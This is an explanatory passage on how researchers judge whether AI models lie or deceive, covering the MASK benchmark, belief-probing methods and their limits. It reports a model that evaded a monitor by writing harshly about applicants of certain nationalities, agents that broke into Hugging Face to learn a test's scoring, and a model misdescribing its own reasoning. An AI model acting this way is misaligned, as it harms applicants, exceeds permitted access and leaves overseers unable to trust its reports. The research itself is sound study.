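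Many things mislead without meeting these conditions. A stick insect fools birds because of the shape of its body, and an opossum plays dead by instinct. A poker player who bluffs, by contrast, acts on a belief about what her opponent will think, and would act differently if that belief changed.

Smith and colleagues discuss a model whose place on this scale is unclear. Researchers trained it to summarise loan applications, and rewarded it when a second copy of the model, reading only the summaries, favoured applicants of certain nationalities. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the other applicants more critically, which the monitor did not penalise. It may have planned to hide what it was doing, or it may just have acquired a habit of writing harshly about those applicants. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely because the training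 was so narrow, but say that only further investigation could settle the question.

One way to avoid the problem of intention is to look for lies, defined as statements that a model believes to be false, whatever its purpose in making them. MASK, a 2025 honesty benchmark by Richard Ren and colleagues, does this by comparing what a model says when a prompt puts pressure on it with what it says when the question is neutral. This separates honesty from accuracy, because a model that is sincerely wrong gives the same wrong answer both times. Smolin and Wilder point out that the method assumes researchers can find out what a model believes, and their own results give that assumption some support for strong models.

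A prompt that pressures a model to lie may also change what the model believes. Suppose a model tells a neutral questioner that it is probably raining in Leeds. In a second conversation, its instructions describe a tourist office that wants visitors to stay cheerful, and add that today's weather is excellent. The model then tells a visitor that it is dry. This may be a lie, but the model may also have believed the instructions. Smith and colleagues found that prompts can sometimes seem to alter a model's beliefs in this way, so a statement that contradicts an earlier one may still be honest. In their example from MASK, the model is also given a fictional role, and it may only be playing that role.

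An experimenter could ask further questions in the second conversation. If the model believes the day is dry, it should tell the visitor to leave her umbrella behind and let the hotel hang its washing outside. If it says the day is dry but advises the hotel to use the tumble dryer, it probably never believed the forecast.

This method works best on careless liars. A skilful liar acts exactly like someone who believes what he says, so the hidden number that best predicts his answers may measure the belief he is pretending to have. Yamin and colleagues accept that their tests would not expose deliberate misreporting by a sufficiently sophisticated system. They describe a pass as closer to a failure to refute a model's report than to proof of it.

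Researchers sometimes train a model to deceive, so that they know in advance what it is trying to do. Smith and colleagues consider this promising but think it raises much the same questions about what the model believes and wants. Another problem is that, according to *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, models trained on a narrow behaviour often contradict themselves when asked the same question again, including when the question is about themselves. If such a model has no stable view of a matter, it may have nothing definite to lie about.

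Despite these difficulties, investigators do attribute motives to AI systems when something goes wrong. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on OpenAI agents that had broken into the company Hugging Face during a test. It concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. METR based this conclusion on the agents' behaviour, their reasoning and how they worked together.

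Written reasoning is useful evidence for such a judgement. In 2025 Smith and colleagues thought it a sound basis for labelling current models deceptive or honest, though perhaps not later ones. But models sometimes misdescribe their own processes, as Claude did when it explained how it had added two numbers, so it helps if the attributed motive also predicts what the agents do. An agent that wanted to understand the scoring would keep looking after it had found the answers, but one that wanted only the answers would have no reason to.
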